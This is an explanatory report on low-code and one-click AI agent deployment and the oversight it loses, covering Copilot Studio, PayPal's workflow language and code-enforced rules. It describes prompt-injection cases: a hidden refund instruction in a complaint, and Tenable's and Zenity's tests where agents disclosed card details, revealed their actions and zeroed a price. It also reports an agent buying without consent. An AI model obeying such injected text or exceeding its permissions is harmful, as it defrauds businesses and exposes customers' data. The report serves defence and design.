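# Low-code and one-click deployment of AI agents: what is gained and what oversight is lost

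## How low-code agents are built and put into use

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human involvement. A tool is a function the model can call, such as searching a database or sending an email. Low-code platforms let people build applications mainly through forms, diagrams or configuration, so office staff who do not program can now build agents. Some platforms are "no-code", meaning the builder sees no code at all. One-click deployment then puts the agent into use with a single command, without a separate engineering release.

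Low-code tools are attractive because they are fast and let the person who knows the refund policy build the refund agent. An engineering release is slow partly because several people review the software before customers use it. A publish button can remove that review along with the delay, a drawback that is easier to miss than the benefits. IDM's *Gartner Flags Governance Risks in AI Agents* reports that the research firm Gartner expects business teams to build agents with very little help from IT, and finds that many of these teams are unready, with poorly trained staff and inadequate governance.

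### An agent that answers refund emails

Suppose the customer-service manager of a small online shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. She builds it in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent builder. A person who builds an agent on a low-code platform, as she does, is usually called a maker.

She begins by describing the job in a sentence or two, and the platform drafts the agent's instructions from that description. Microsoft tells newcomers in its *Quickstart* that "You don't need data scientists or developers". She edits the draft in ordinary English, within a limit of 8,000 characters. She instructs the agent to look up the order, refund it if the parcel arrived less than 30 days ago and cost under £50, and otherwise pass the email to a colleague. She attaches the shop's refund policy for the agent to consult. The platform supplies the language model.

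Next she adds one tool to find an order, one to issue a refund and one to send a reply. Each can work through a connector, a prebuilt link that connects to another system and holds the credentials for it. She signs in to the payment service once, while building the agent, and the agent keeps using her sign-in. This setting is called maker credentials, and it means that the agent reaches other systems with its builder's access rights, whoever is using it.

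The last part is a trigger, an event that starts the agent without anyone typing to it. In Microsoft's beginner training module *Make your agent autonomous in Copilot Studio*, learners build a trigger that fires when a new email reaches a monitored Outlook inbox, which is almost exactly the one she needs.

Once the agent is live, a customer's email starts a sequence that Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* describes in general form. The trigger sends the agent a message, called the payload, with information about the event and often further instructions from the maker. The model reads the payload alongside its standing instructions and the written descriptions of the tools, then picks one or more tools to call. It can use only tools the maker has defined, but it selects the tools and their inputs afresh for each email. Microsoft advises makers to keep to fewer than 15 consecutive actions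 because complex agents can struggle to run longer sequences reliably.

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* distinguishes traditional workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, which control their own decisions as results come in. Copilot Studio offers both. Microsoft's *Copilot Studio FAQ* (2025) describes its agent flows as "fixed automation pathways", and such a flow might handle most of the processing for refunds that depend on a date and an amount. In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries similarly ask organisations with repetitive tasks to consider alternatives to agents, including dropping low-value processes altogether, because these alternatives may carry less risk.

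### Two meanings of one-click deployment

The refund agent starts reacting to incoming email only after the manager presses Publish and confirms. Publishing updates the agent on every channel she has connected, such as the shop's website or Teams. Microsoft says this takes a few minutes. Customers in the middle of a conversation keep the old version until they start a new session. Microsoft runs the servers, so the shop doesn't have to patch them, but it also can't inspect most of the software between its instructions and the model.

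Cloud hosts, which rent out servers, use "one-click" to mean launching a ready-made server image, a copy of a disk with an operating system and the agent software already on it. DigitalOcean offers an image for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people talk to through WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack and that can manage email, browse the web and run commands. Vultr offers a similar one. The image described in DigitalOcean's *OpenClaw*, a catalogue page from July 2026, comes with firewall rules and a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach. Setup takes more than one click, because the customer still has to log in through a terminal, choose a model provider, paste in the key that the provider uses to bill for the model, pair a dashboard with the server and connect a messaging account.

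Here the customer runs the machine. Under DigitalOcean's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the host secures the premises and the virtualisation software that divides one computer into many rented ones, while the customer secures the operating system and controls who has access. *How to Run OpenClaw with DigitalOcean* (Dugan, 2026) recommends the image to solo developers who want a fast, self-contained setup. For teams running a live service, it recommends the company's App Platform, which restarts failed programs automatically.

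The platform provider is the company that supplies the builder and usually runs the agents made with it. The deployer is the organisation or person that puts an agent to use. For the refund agent, Microsoft is the platform provider and the shop is the deployer. Someone who launches OpenClaw on a rented server is a deployer without a platform provider, because the server's host is not responsible for the operating system or the software running on it.

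### The ordinary route to production

In a company with a mature engineering department, a software change passes six checkpoints before it reaches production, the live system that customers use. Many firms skip some of these checkpoints, and a firm with one developer may skip nearly all of them, so the six serve here as a standard for comparison rather than a description of how every company works.

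| Step | What it lets someone see | On a hosted low-code platform |
|---|---|---|
| Code review: a second programmer reads the change | The exact logic, and what differs from the last version | Skipped unless the organisation adds it |
| Automated tests: a program reruns known cases after every change | Whether something that used to work has broken | Largely gives way to trial by hand |
| Test environment: a copy of the live system with dummy data | How the change behaves next to other systems, at no risk to customers | Kept in part |
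| Security review: a specialist looks for ways to abuse the system | Excess access and exposed data | Kept for the platform, partly automated for the agent |
| Staged release: a small share of users gets the change first | Failures that only real use brings out, while few people suffer them | Optional, by hand |
| Named owner: one person answers for the system | Whom to call, and who may switch it off | The maker's account stands in |

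Code review is the clearest loss. In the Quickstart, the maker presses Publish, then presses it again in a confirmation box, and no second person is involved. A colleague should probably read the instructions, but would learn less from them than from a code review, because an instruction like "be generous with regular customers" leaves open what the model will do.

Makers still test their agents, but less formally. The maker tries the agent in a chat panel, changes something and tries again. For triggers, Microsoft's *Add an event trigger* describes a manual procedure in which the maker causes the event once, picks that instance from a list and watches how the agent reacts on a map of its activity. This works reasonably well for catching a missing input, but poorly for noticing that an edit has broken a case the maker tried earlier. Copilot Studio keeps the draft separate from the published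 version, which provides some of the benefits of a test environment. But the draft can use the maker's real connections, so a trial refund may send real money unless she has set up a dummy payment account.

Security review is split between Microsoft and the customer. Microsoft systematically searches its hosting platforms for ways they could be attacked, a process called threat modelling, which gives a small shop a review it could not afford on its own. This review does not settle whether a particular agent should have a tool for issuing refunds. Automatic rules address some of the remaining risks. An administrator's data policies determine which triggers makers may use, and makers see a warning about their credentials before they publish an agent with a trigger.

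An organisation can release an agent in stages. Microsoft advises makers to publish only to themselves first and widen the audience later. Some employers also restrict where agents can be published. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Copilot Studio (Full) Basics*, staff can publish to Teams and Microsoft's own chat, but other channels require extra money, contracts and approvals. Controls on ownership are weaker. The maker's account identifies who built the agent, but she may never have agreed to be responsible for every refund it makes. If she changes jobs, the agent may keep running on her sign-in until somebody notices.

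On a rented server the customer inherits the host's choices about firewalls and sandboxes and has to supply all six steps personally.

Low-code platforms give the maker a working agent much sooner. Mehta, Raut and colleagues (2025) compared these platforms with custom code for building course chatbots in *LLM Chatbot-Creation Approaches*. They found that the platforms cut development time by handling tasks such as database connections and server management, but that makers lost fine control over prompts and performance. The chatbots were prototypes that answered students' questions, so they are weak evidence about agents that spend money.

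### Testing, access control and accountability

The six steps serve three kinds of oversight. Testing means checking what an agent does, both before and after release. Access control means deciding who may use the agent, which systems and data it can reach, and with whose rights. Accountability means being able to establish what the agent did and having someone who answers for it. CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, listed "privilege escalation, emergent behaviors, and accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced the six agencies' guidance. The risks are that systems gain access they should not have, that they behave in ways nobody designed, and that nobody can say who is responsible.

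Access control starts with least privilege, which NIST's glossary entry *least privilege* defines as restricting access to "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". The refund agent needs to read orders and pay back small sums. The manager's account can probably also change prices and export the customer list, and an agent that runs on its maker's credentials may inherit all of those rights. For some time, event triggers in Copilot Studio could run only on the maker's credentials. In a notice that the IT firm itelio reposted, Microsoft announced a public preview, due on 30 July 2026, of triggers that run on the end user's credentials instead. Another option is to give the agent its own account, called an agent identity, so that an administrator can tell its rights and actions apart from a person's.

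Excess access matters more for agents than for most software because of prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as data but follows it as an instruction. A customer could add a line in white type at the bottom of a complaint, telling the agent that the order qualifies for a full refund whatever its date. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the user's text to the database in a way that never lets it run as a command. A language model has no such separation between data and instructions. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, and a trigger payload can put the maker's instructions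 and the customer's words in the same message. David C thinks there is a good chance that the problem will never be properly fixed.

David C advises limiting the damage. He passes on a rule from a conversation between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Anyone can email a shop, so applying the rule strictly would take the refund tool away from the refund agent. David C also recommends safeguards in ordinary code outside the model, which suit this case better. The refund tool could reject any refund over £50 or for a parcel older than 30 days, regardless of the model's output. A maker who knows about prompt injection can arrange this, but one who has only followed the Quickstart would have no particular reason to.

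Accountability for an agent's actions depends on records such as execution traces and agent registries. An execution trace records the inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results of one run. Copilot Studio's Activity page, for example, shows triggers and the agent's reactions step by step. Without a trace, a manager who finds an odd refund cannot tell which email prompted it. An agent registry lists an organisation's agents with their owners, permissions and status, so that people other than an agent's builder can find out that it exists.

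### What an agent adds to an old problem

For decades, offices have used tools that let them build software with less help from programmers. Fourth-generation languages let people describe the report or form they wanted and left the computer to work out much of the procedure. Rapid application development tools followed in the 1990s, and the analyst firm Forrester coined the term "low-code" in 2014. Complex logic still tended to need a programmer. The *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development* (2025) covers the newest stage, platforms that can produce a working prototype from a plain-English description alone.

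Systems that departments adopt outside central IT are called shadow IT. Bank of America's staff began buying personal computers in late 1981 and charging them as office supplies. The purchasing department found out the following summer from unusually large orders at a chain of computer shops, and the bank responded with a proper budget and a standard machine. Companies still often respond to shadow IT by finding out what people are using and then offering an approved version. According to IDM, Gartner likewise presents no-code agent builders as a sanctioned alternative to "shadow AI", the AI tools that employees use without permission.

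Low-code agents reuse many of the tools built for earlier low-code software. Microsoft notes that Copilot Studio uses the same connectors as Power Platform, the company's existing low-code suite. The larger change came in late 2024, when Microsoft released event triggers in public preview and agents could "operate autonomously in the background", according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* (2024).

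If a spreadsheet macro that approves refunds contains a mistake, it makes the same mistake every time it gets the same order, and a colleague can open it and find the faulty line. An agent chooses its actions at run time, in response to text that its maker has never seen and that strangers may have written. Its settings show which tools it has but give only a rough idea of how it will handle new emails, so a colleague who takes it over has to test it, read its traces and keep its access narrow. Developers can recover some of the macro's readability with a workflow language, a restricted notation that states an agent's steps, branches and tools as data. An engine runs the workflow, and the model makes only the choices the workflow leaves to it.

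## PayPal's workflow language: faster changes and the checks they pass by

PayPal, the online payments company, described a workflow language of this kind in 2025. Its engineers wanted colleagues to be able to change shopping agents by editing a file, without writing and releasing new software. They say a change that used to take 8.5 hours now takes two.

The language's automatic checks run before the agent does and catch many of the mistakes people make when building a workflow. They give much less assurance about what the agent will do with a customer's money. The feature that makes changes fast also lets them reach customers without a code review.

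### Steps, tools and functions

PayPal calls a program in this language a pipeline. It is a list of steps that an engine carries out in order. Some steps contain smaller pipelines, which run only if a condition holds, or once for each item in a list. All the steps share a set of named variables. These are the main ones:

| Step | What the engine does | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| setValue | Stores a value in a variable | Yes |
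| runPipelineWhen | Runs a smaller pipeline if a condition holds | Yes, given the variables |
| forEach | Runs a smaller pipeline for each item in a list | Yes, given the list |
| function | Runs a named piece of ordinary code | Yes |
| chatRequest | Sends text to the model, without tools | No, the model writes the reply |
| toolRequest | Sends text to the model, with tools it may call | No, the model also picks the tools and their inputs |
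| addResponse | Adds an item to what the customer gets back | Yes, apart from any model text in it |

The difference between functions and tools matters for oversight. The pipeline calls a function directly, so the function runs whenever the engine reaches that line, regardless of the model's output at that point. The pipeline only registers tools, and at a toolRequest step the model chooses which of them to call, if any. Someone reading the file can therefore find the exact condition under which each function runs, but can find only which tools the model might use.

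Without its punctuation, a short shopping pipeline adapted from one of PayPal's examples looks like this:

```
1  addTool       searchTool, cartTool
2  addMessage    the customer's request
3  toolRequest   model        (reply goes into toolResponse)
4  if toolResponse contains "search":
5      function      searchProducts
6      toolRequest   model    (reply goes into toolResponse)
7  if toolResponse contains "checkout":
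8      function      processCheckout
```

Suppose a customer wants a gaming laptop for under $1,000. Lines 1 and 2 register two tools and add her request to the conversation. At line 3 the engine sends everything to the model, which replies that it will search for laptops in that price range. Line 4 checks for the word "search", which is in the reply, so the engine runs the searchProducts function at line 5 and sends the results back to the model at line 6. The model then replies that the second laptop has the best graphics card. Line 7 checks for the word "checkout", which is absent, and the run ends.

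PayPal's software compiles the pipeline into JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields and lists. Engines written in Java, Python or Go can run the same JSON. Because the pipeline is data, a company can keep it in a database, compare two versions line by line, or replace one version with another.

The language deliberately prevents a pipeline from running arbitrary code or calling itself without limit, which rules out several kinds of crash. Developers who need more can write a custom function that calls the model directly. PayPal concedes that this breaks the approach, because the logic is then in ordinary code that someone reading the pipeline can't see.

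### PayPal's results on 1,000 sessions

PayPal compared its workflow language with an ordinary program that chained functions together. Both versions used OpenAI's GPT-4o model and the same tools, and PayPal evaluated them on 1,000 real customer sessions.

| Measure | Ordinary program | Workflow language | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development time | 48 hours | 16 hours | −67% |
| Time to add a tool or change the workflow | 8.5 hours | 2.0 hours | −76% |
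| Lines of code | 850 | 220 | −74% |
| Average steps to finish a task | 9.2 | 6.4 | −30% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 78% | 89% | +11 points |

In one example session, a customer asked for a laptop, asked the agent to put the second result in the cart, and then asked for available coupons. The pipeline needed 6 steps and the ordinary program 11, mainly because the pipeline ran some steps in parallel and took shorter routes through its branches.

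PayPal gives no margin of error for the success rates, but it is easy to estimate one. If each version handled 1,000 separate sessions, and the sessions were independent of each other, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 1000 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 1000) ≈ 0.016,

or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from 7.8 to 14.2 points. If the two versions split the 1,000 sessions equally, the interval widens to between 6.4 and 15.6. If both versions handled the same 1,000 requests, the margin depends on how often one succeeded where the other failed, and lies somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5 points either side of 11. Chance is a poor explanation for the gain under any of these assumptions.

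The design of the comparison is a bigger worry. PayPal compared its own language with a single ordinary program, in one line of business, and acknowledges that it did not compare it with other workflow languages. A team that rewrites an 850-line program will often improve it in any language, because the team has learnt where the first version went wrong. The development hours are even weaker evidence, because PayPal gives one figure for each version and does not say how many developers or tasks it covers.

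PayPal credits the shorter runs to explicit control flow, in which the file fixes the order of the steps. That may be right for PayPal, but explicit control flow does not help everywhere. Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, tested three designs on 97 simulated banking tasks with five language models. In one, a state machine, code moved the agent through fixed phases such as verification, planning and execution, and limited its tools in each phase. When the agent had exactly the documents each task required, the state machine significantly lowered success on four of the five models. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, success fell from 46% to 20%. PayPal's pipelines restrict the model less, so both results can be true.

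Some of the figures in PayPal's summary differ from its results. The summary gives a 60% cut in development time, but the drop from 48 hours to 16 is 67%. It also gives a threefold gain in "deployment velocity", which PayPal did not list among its measurements, although 48 divided by 16 is also three. It describes workflows of under 50 lines replacing more than 500, while the comparison had 220 lines against 850, though these may be different workflows. It says the evaluation took place in a system that handles millions of interactions a day, but the measured results come from 1,000 sessions in what PayPal elsewhere calls preliminary testing. These mismatches don't overturn the result, but the comparison figures are better to use than the summary's.

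### What the checks can establish

PayPal's software makes three static checks on a pipeline, meaning that it examines the file before the agent runs. The first confirms that every block opens and closes properly and that steps nest in permitted ways. The second flags any step that uses a variable before another step has set it. The third compares each tool call with the inputs the tool requires, so that a refund tool cannot run without an order number. During a run, the engine also checks things that can't be determined beforehand, such as whether a product record has a price.

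In the shopping pipeline, these checks should catch a misspelt variable name or an unclosed branch. They cannot catch the problem in line 7.

If the model instead tells the same customer at line 6 that the second laptop has the best graphics card and adds, "Shall I take you to checkout?", the reply contains the word "checkout", so the engine runs processCheckout and the customer has bought a laptop she only asked to see. A reply promising not to go to checkout without her permission would have the same effect. Conversely, if she agrees to buy and the model replies "Placing your order now", nothing happens. The example can buy at the wrong time even though it passes all the structural checks: every variable exists, every block closes and every function has its inputs. PayPal printed it to illustrate branching, and its live shop may well be stricter.

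PayPal also gives formal rules for how the engine moves from one step to the next, and concludes that execution is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same path. This is true of the rules for setting a variable and choosing a branch. But a model writes the contents of the variable toolResponse, and it may word its reply differently from one customer to the next, which can change the branch the engine takes.

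A better condition for line 7 would be a variable that only the customer's click on a "Buy" button can set. A static check could help enforce this, but it would have to be a different kind from PayPal's three. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's workflow as a diagram of steps joined by arrows. To test whether a person must always approve a sensitive action, its software deletes every human step and looks for a remaining path from the start to that action. If one exists, the agent can act without approval. The shopping pipeline would fail this check because it has no human step.

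This sort of check covers every path in the diagram, including those that no test happens to take. Xavier and colleagues simulated ten random runs of each of 18 workflows. In one workflow, all ten runs missed a path on which the agent drafted an email that no human reviewed, but the static check found that path. Of the 18 workflows, they found 5 with structural defects, such as a step that led nowhere, and 10 with no human step, though some of those 10 did low-risk work that hardly needed one. They wrote the workflows themselves and deliberately included typical mistakes, so the counts show that the software can find such defects but don't measure how common they are.

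The check is reliable only if the steps in the diagram are labelled correctly. For one popular framework, the software identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so a step called "human_review" that approves everything automatically would pass. The check also doesn't cover what the model writes, so it can prove that a customer must click before paying but not that the model described the right laptop to her.

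PayPal lists further safety rules that apply while an agent runs. Two of them come with formulas, and neither formula works as printed. The first limits the number of steps a pipeline may take:

maximum steps ≤ log(number of goals) × number of tools.

Under the formula, an agent with a single goal may take no steps, however many tools it has, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For the customer with three requests, the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so an agent would need at least six tools to be allowed the six steps that PayPal reports. The formula also allows more steps to an agent with more tools, which is odd for a restraint because that agent can already do more damage.

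The second formula is meant to keep an agent's actions in line with its goals. An action passes if its contribution to at least one goal exceeds a threshold. PayPal doesn't specify how to calculate the contribution or what the threshold is, so nobody else could apply the rule. Even a sensible definition would not stop the unwanted purchase. If the customer's goal is to buy a laptop, checking out contributes to it more than any other action, and the formula doesn't penalize acting too early.

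A third rule, which has no formula, would help by requiring a person to confirm critical actions. The checkout example does not use it, and none of PayPal's three structural checks would detect that it is missing.

### Changing an agent while it runs

PayPal can keep its pipelines in a database or a configuration service, and the engine can load a new version without a restart, which engineers call hot-swapping. When an agent misbehaved, the team could return to the previous version at once. It could also give different versions to different customers and compare the results, which cut experiment time from days to hours. Staff who were not engineers could change what an agent did, within limits the engineers had set.

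Some of these advantages improve safety. If the manager in the refund example typed £500 instead of £50, restoring yesterday's file would stop further losses in seconds, though it wouldn't recover refunds already sent. An ordinary release might take hours.

PayPal acknowledges that hot-swapping gives up some type safety, which protects against one step passing another the wrong kind of data, and considers this worthwhile in testing environments. Such errors can do more harm in a live shop, which may also lose the code review that normally comes before a release. Anyone who can write to the database can change a hot-swapped agent, so a company has to treat that access as seriously as access to the program itself.

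An incident at Elon Musk's company xAI in May 2025 shows how this can go wrong even with a review process. Someone changed the standing instructions of its chatbot Grok, which then brought up theories about "white genocide" in its replies. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had bypassed the company's code review for prompts. xAI reversed the change and promised further checks on employees' changes. VentureBeat reported that the company also began publishing Grok's instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on each edit.

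PayPal handles this problem in the usual way, by keeping each pipeline as a file in a system that records every version, who changed it and when. Before a change goes live, a colleague can read a diff, which shows the lines that differ between two versions. This restores much of what code review provides. The team can also return to an exact copy of an earlier version, and anyone who later has to explain what the agent was doing on a particular day has a record to consult. A readable notation makes the colleague's job easier. *AgentSPEX* (2026) introduces a later workflow language and includes a user study in which that language proved easier to interpret than a popular agent framework.

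Reviewers learn less from a diff when the changed line is an instruction to a model. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to make its coding agent, Claude Code, less wordy. It limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final reply. The instruction was easy to read, and weeks of internal testing had turned up no problems, but together with other prompt changes it made the agent's code worse. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic ran broader tests only after it began investigating complaints, and that these showed a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

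Anthropic rolled back the change quickly once it had found the cause, but finding the cause was slow. Two other changes had affected different groups of users on different dates, and at first the company could not distinguish the complaints from ordinary variation in feedback. A team that swaps pipelines several times a day, with different customers on different versions, is likely to have the same problem. A reviewer who reads the diff still needs tests of how the agent behaves, and reading each change takes a person's time.

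Some changes never appear in a diff. PayPal's engine ranks tools partly by how often each has succeeded in the past, so an agent can start choosing different tools while its file stays the same. The model's supplier may also update the model without changing its name. To reproduce how an agent behaved on a given day, a team would need to record the model version and the tool rankings along with the pipeline.

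Versioned files also protect an agent only if the engine refuses pipelines from any other source. Xavier and colleagues suggest putting their check in the automated release process, where the person editing a workflow cannot disable the check. They add that its guarantees no longer hold if the workflow changes while running and is not rechecked. With hot-swapping, the check must therefore run every time the engine loads a file. This is practical, since checking even a 5,000-step diagram took about a tenth of a second.

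### Putting the rules in code

Early attempts to combine diagrams with language models still gave the model its rules as text. In *Low-code LLM* (Cai, Mao and colleagues, 2023), one model drafted a flowchart for a task, and the user edited it by clicking and dragging. Software then turned the flowchart back into ordinary language and gave it to a second model with an instruction to follow it strictly, but nothing stopped that model from skipping a step. The researchers illustrated the idea with four cases, including a hotel assistant, using a 2023 version of GPT-3.5. They reported close agreement with the users' plans but gave no success rates.

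Commercial platforms have since begun to enforce some rules with fixed logic instead of relying on the model to follow them. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, offers a language, Agent Script, that combines fixed logic with model-written replies. Shrivastava (2026) illustrates the reason in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals*: a prompt can tell a model to verify a customer before sharing order details, but cannot guarantee that the model will do so every time.

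*Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) goes further than PayPal. In its system, built at the Chinese company Alibaba, an expert writes the whole procedure as a program. The model handles only limited jobs inside it, such as interpreting an error log, and never chooses the next step. A travel-planning agent built this way keeps a list of restaurants it has already used and removes them from the options before the model picks the next one, so it can't send the traveller to the same restaurant twice.

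On TravelPlanner, a benchmark that asks agents for itineraries within a budget and other limits, Qiu and colleagues report that 35.56% of plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for the best earlier system using the same model. The figures need some caution. The team describes a test on 1,000 tasks, averaged over three runs, but no whole number of successes out of 3,000 rounds to 35.56%. 64 out of 180 does, and 180 is the size of the benchmark's smaller validation set. The team also reports only 11 violations of common-sense rules in total, which contradicts its own finding that nearly 46% of plans broke at least one.

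A follow-up test has a similar problem. Qiu and colleagues gave the rival systems the same rules in their prompts, and their own system still led by 37.2 to 24.5. The score is supposed to be the average of two pass rates, but in the main results those rates average about 71 for their system and 64 for its closest rival. The follow-up used a smaller sample of tasks, which hardly explains scores so much lower. Without this discrepancy, the lead would be good evidence for enforcing rules in code, since every system had the same information.

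The system broke more of the traveller's explicit requirements than its rival did, 336 against 265, a result that is easier to believe because it is unflattering. Code enforces only the rules written into it, and Qiu and colleagues explain that they had concentrated on the unstated ones. They say that adding checks for the explicit requirements would close the gap.

The best evidence comes from Alibaba's own operations. Engineers there sometimes copy a server's memory to find a fault, which briefly freezes the server. About six times a quarter, someone did this while the server was still handling customers. The new program refuses to make the copy until the server is out of service, and the count fell to zero. This before-and-after figure comes from the company that built the system, but the mechanism is simple enough to make it credible. Writing such programs also takes relatively little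 effort, since the examples run from 87 to 332 lines and a model helps draft them.

In most low-code tools, an arrow in the diagram means that one step follows another or passes data to it. *Toward Causal-Visual Programming* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that makers draw an arrow only where one thing causes another, and that the agent consider only those causes. If a model had learned that fraud often comes with a particular type of account, it would then ignore the account type unless the maker had marked it as a cause.

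The evidence for this idea is thin. Xu and colleagues tested it on a simple statistical classifier, not an agent. They generated 5,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples with two variables, one that determined the answer and one that was only correlated with it in training. They reversed that correlation in the test examples. A classifier that used both variables fell from 93.8% accuracy to 70.0%, while one that used only the true cause stayed at 94.4%. The second classifier did well because the researchers had told it which variable to ignore. A maker who draws the wrong arrow in the diagram would lose that advantage, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that accurate diagrams of complex systems are hard to draw by hand.

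Lim and colleagues offer the clearest guidance on where to put a rule. Their banking agent had to confirm a customer's identity before changing an account. The state machine was supposed to send the agent back to the verification phase if it had skipped that step. However, the code sometimes misidentified the agent's phase, and it did not block changes made in the wrong phase. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, 4.4% of tasks included an unauthorised change, compared with 4.3% for an agent with no such control.

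The team then removed the phases and attached the same rule to the tools that change accounts. Any call to one of these tools before verification returned a request to verify. None of the 467 calls went through before verification, and the agent completed 49% of its tasks, about as many as with no control. The average cost of a task rose from $0.009 to $0.022, partly because the extra verification made some conversations longer. The team tried this version on only one model, but the block does not depend on the model following the rule.

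The same approach would fix the shopping pipeline. If processCheckout itself required the customer to press "Buy" before it ran, a stray mention of checkout would waste one function call and cost her nothing. The check would also remain in place after a hot-swap, because it is in the function's code and not in the pipeline, which a colleague might edit. On a low-code platform, though, that code will usually have to be written by the person who supplies the tool rather than the maker who adds it to an agent.

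## Tenable's travel agent: what a builder's own test does not show

In December 2025 the cyber-security company Tenable published an experiment on an agent whose main safeguard was a rule in its instructions. Its researchers built a travel agent in Copilot Studio with invented customers and card details, and told it to verify a customer's identity before disclosing or changing anything. They then got it to disclose other customers' card details and to set the price of a trip to zero. A builder who had tested the same agent in a few ordinary conversations would probably have found nothing wrong.

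### The experiment

According to Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), the researchers stored the bookings in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared files and lists, and gave the agent three tools. The first created bookings. The second, "get item", fetched a booking so the agent could send the customer a summary. The third, "update item", let customers change their dates or number of guests. The agent could also consult a price list of extras such as spa days and private tours.

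The researchers first asked the agent which actions it could perform, and it declined to answer. They reworded the request using a known type of prompt injection, and it listed every action with a description.

Tenable's researchers next asked the agent for bookings 23 to 25. They had chosen the tool "get item" over the similar "get items" because they expected it to limit each customer to one booking at a time. The agent called the tool three times and returned all three bookings in one message, including card details. Finally, the researchers used a prompt injection to make the agent change a price from $1,000 to $0.

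Watson (2025), in *Tenable hack of Copilot AI agent exposes fraud risks*, attributes the second step, the leak of card details, to malicious instructions, but Tenable reports that a straightforward request was enough. If so, a curious customer with no knowledge of hacking could have done the same, especially since sequential booking numbers are easy to guess. A maker could also have found the problem by trying the same request.

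The zero price was only an entry in a list. A travel company that charges the listed price would lose $1,000, but one that bills from a separate system might catch the mismatch.

Tenable tested only one agent, which it built in order to attack. Tenable also sells a product for securing AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in alarming results. It gives no success rate for its attacks and no estimate of how many real agents have the same weaknesses. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for overseeing them, since May 2026, but that figure does not show how many of them can read card numbers or edit prices.

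An earlier test by another security company, Zenity Labs, offers some support. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) describes how Zenity copied the design of an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Zenity emailed the copy a prompt injection, and it replied with customer data. Its author is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports, but took this one seriously because Microsoft's security team had.

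Neither Tenable's account nor the reports by Watson, Petri and Ynetnews include a response from Microsoft. The company did respond to a different flaw in June 2025, when researchers found a way to extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for Office. It told Fortune (2025) that it had already fixed the problem and that no customers were affected. Microsoft could fix that flaw because it runs the assistant itself. The weaknesses in Tenable's agent would be harder for Microsoft to fix centrally, because they came from choices that each maker makes separately.

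Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* calls the finding a critical vulnerability in the Copilot Studio platform. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* attributes the weakness to how the agent interprets instructions, not to the platform's code. Petri's account is more accurate, since both SharePoint tools worked as intended. But Microsoft could make the risk easier for a maker to notice.

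### Two failures with different causes

The disclosure happened because nothing outside the model enforced the identity check. The rule was only an instruction to the model. The "get item" tool requires just a booking number, so it returns the booking whether or not the agent has verified anyone's identity.

To enforce the rule, the company could have customers sign in on its website before they talk to the agent. A fixed workflow would take the customer's account from the sign-in, not from anything typed in the conversation, and compare it with the account on the booking. If the two didn't match, the workflow would return nothing. Even if the model requested bookings 23 to 25, it would receive only those that belonged to the customer. Lim and colleagues' banking agent, which could not change an account until its tools had confirmed a verification, worked on the same principle.

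Since autumn 2026, makers have been able to build this more easily because Copilot Studio lets them create agents and deterministic workflows in one place (Moore, 2026, *Build apps, workflows, and agents together*). But they still have to realise that the identity rule belongs in the workflow.

The free trip had another cause. The agent needed permission to edit bookings so that customers could change their dates, but the permission covered the whole booking, including the price. Enforcing the identity check would not have prevented it, because a verified customer could still have set the price of her own trip to zero. Locking the price would have prevented it, but would not have protected anyone's card details.

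Tenable recommends limiting an agent's write access to particular fields, even if the company has to split its data to do so. The travel company could move prices to a second list that the agent can read but not edit. Or it could replace "update item" with a narrower tool that accepts only a booking number and two dates. The model would then have nowhere to enter a price, even if a customer persuaded it to try.

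The same approach works for read access. The agent could reveal card details because they were in the same record as the travel dates. Petri suggests isolating or masking such fields, and the agent doesn't need a full card number to summarize a trip.

A newer model may follow the identity rule more reliably, so Tenable's 2025 result is weak evidence of how often an agent would break it today. The price problem will probably persist, because it comes from the tool's permissions, which a better model does not change.

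### What the maker sees in the preview pane

Suppose the maker of this agent tests it before publishing. She opens the preview pane and asks about a test booking in her own name. The agent asks her to confirm who she is, she does, and it sends an accurate summary. An enforced check would have looked the same to her. She may repeat the test five times and grow more confident each time, but she has learnt only that the agent follows the rule when nobody prompts it to do otherwise.

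Then she moves her trip back by a week. The agent changes the dates and confirms them, and the price stays at $1,000 because she didn't mention it. She can't tell from the conversation that the agent could have changed it. Tenable similarly says in Watson's report that non-technical staff may not see which fields their agents can change.

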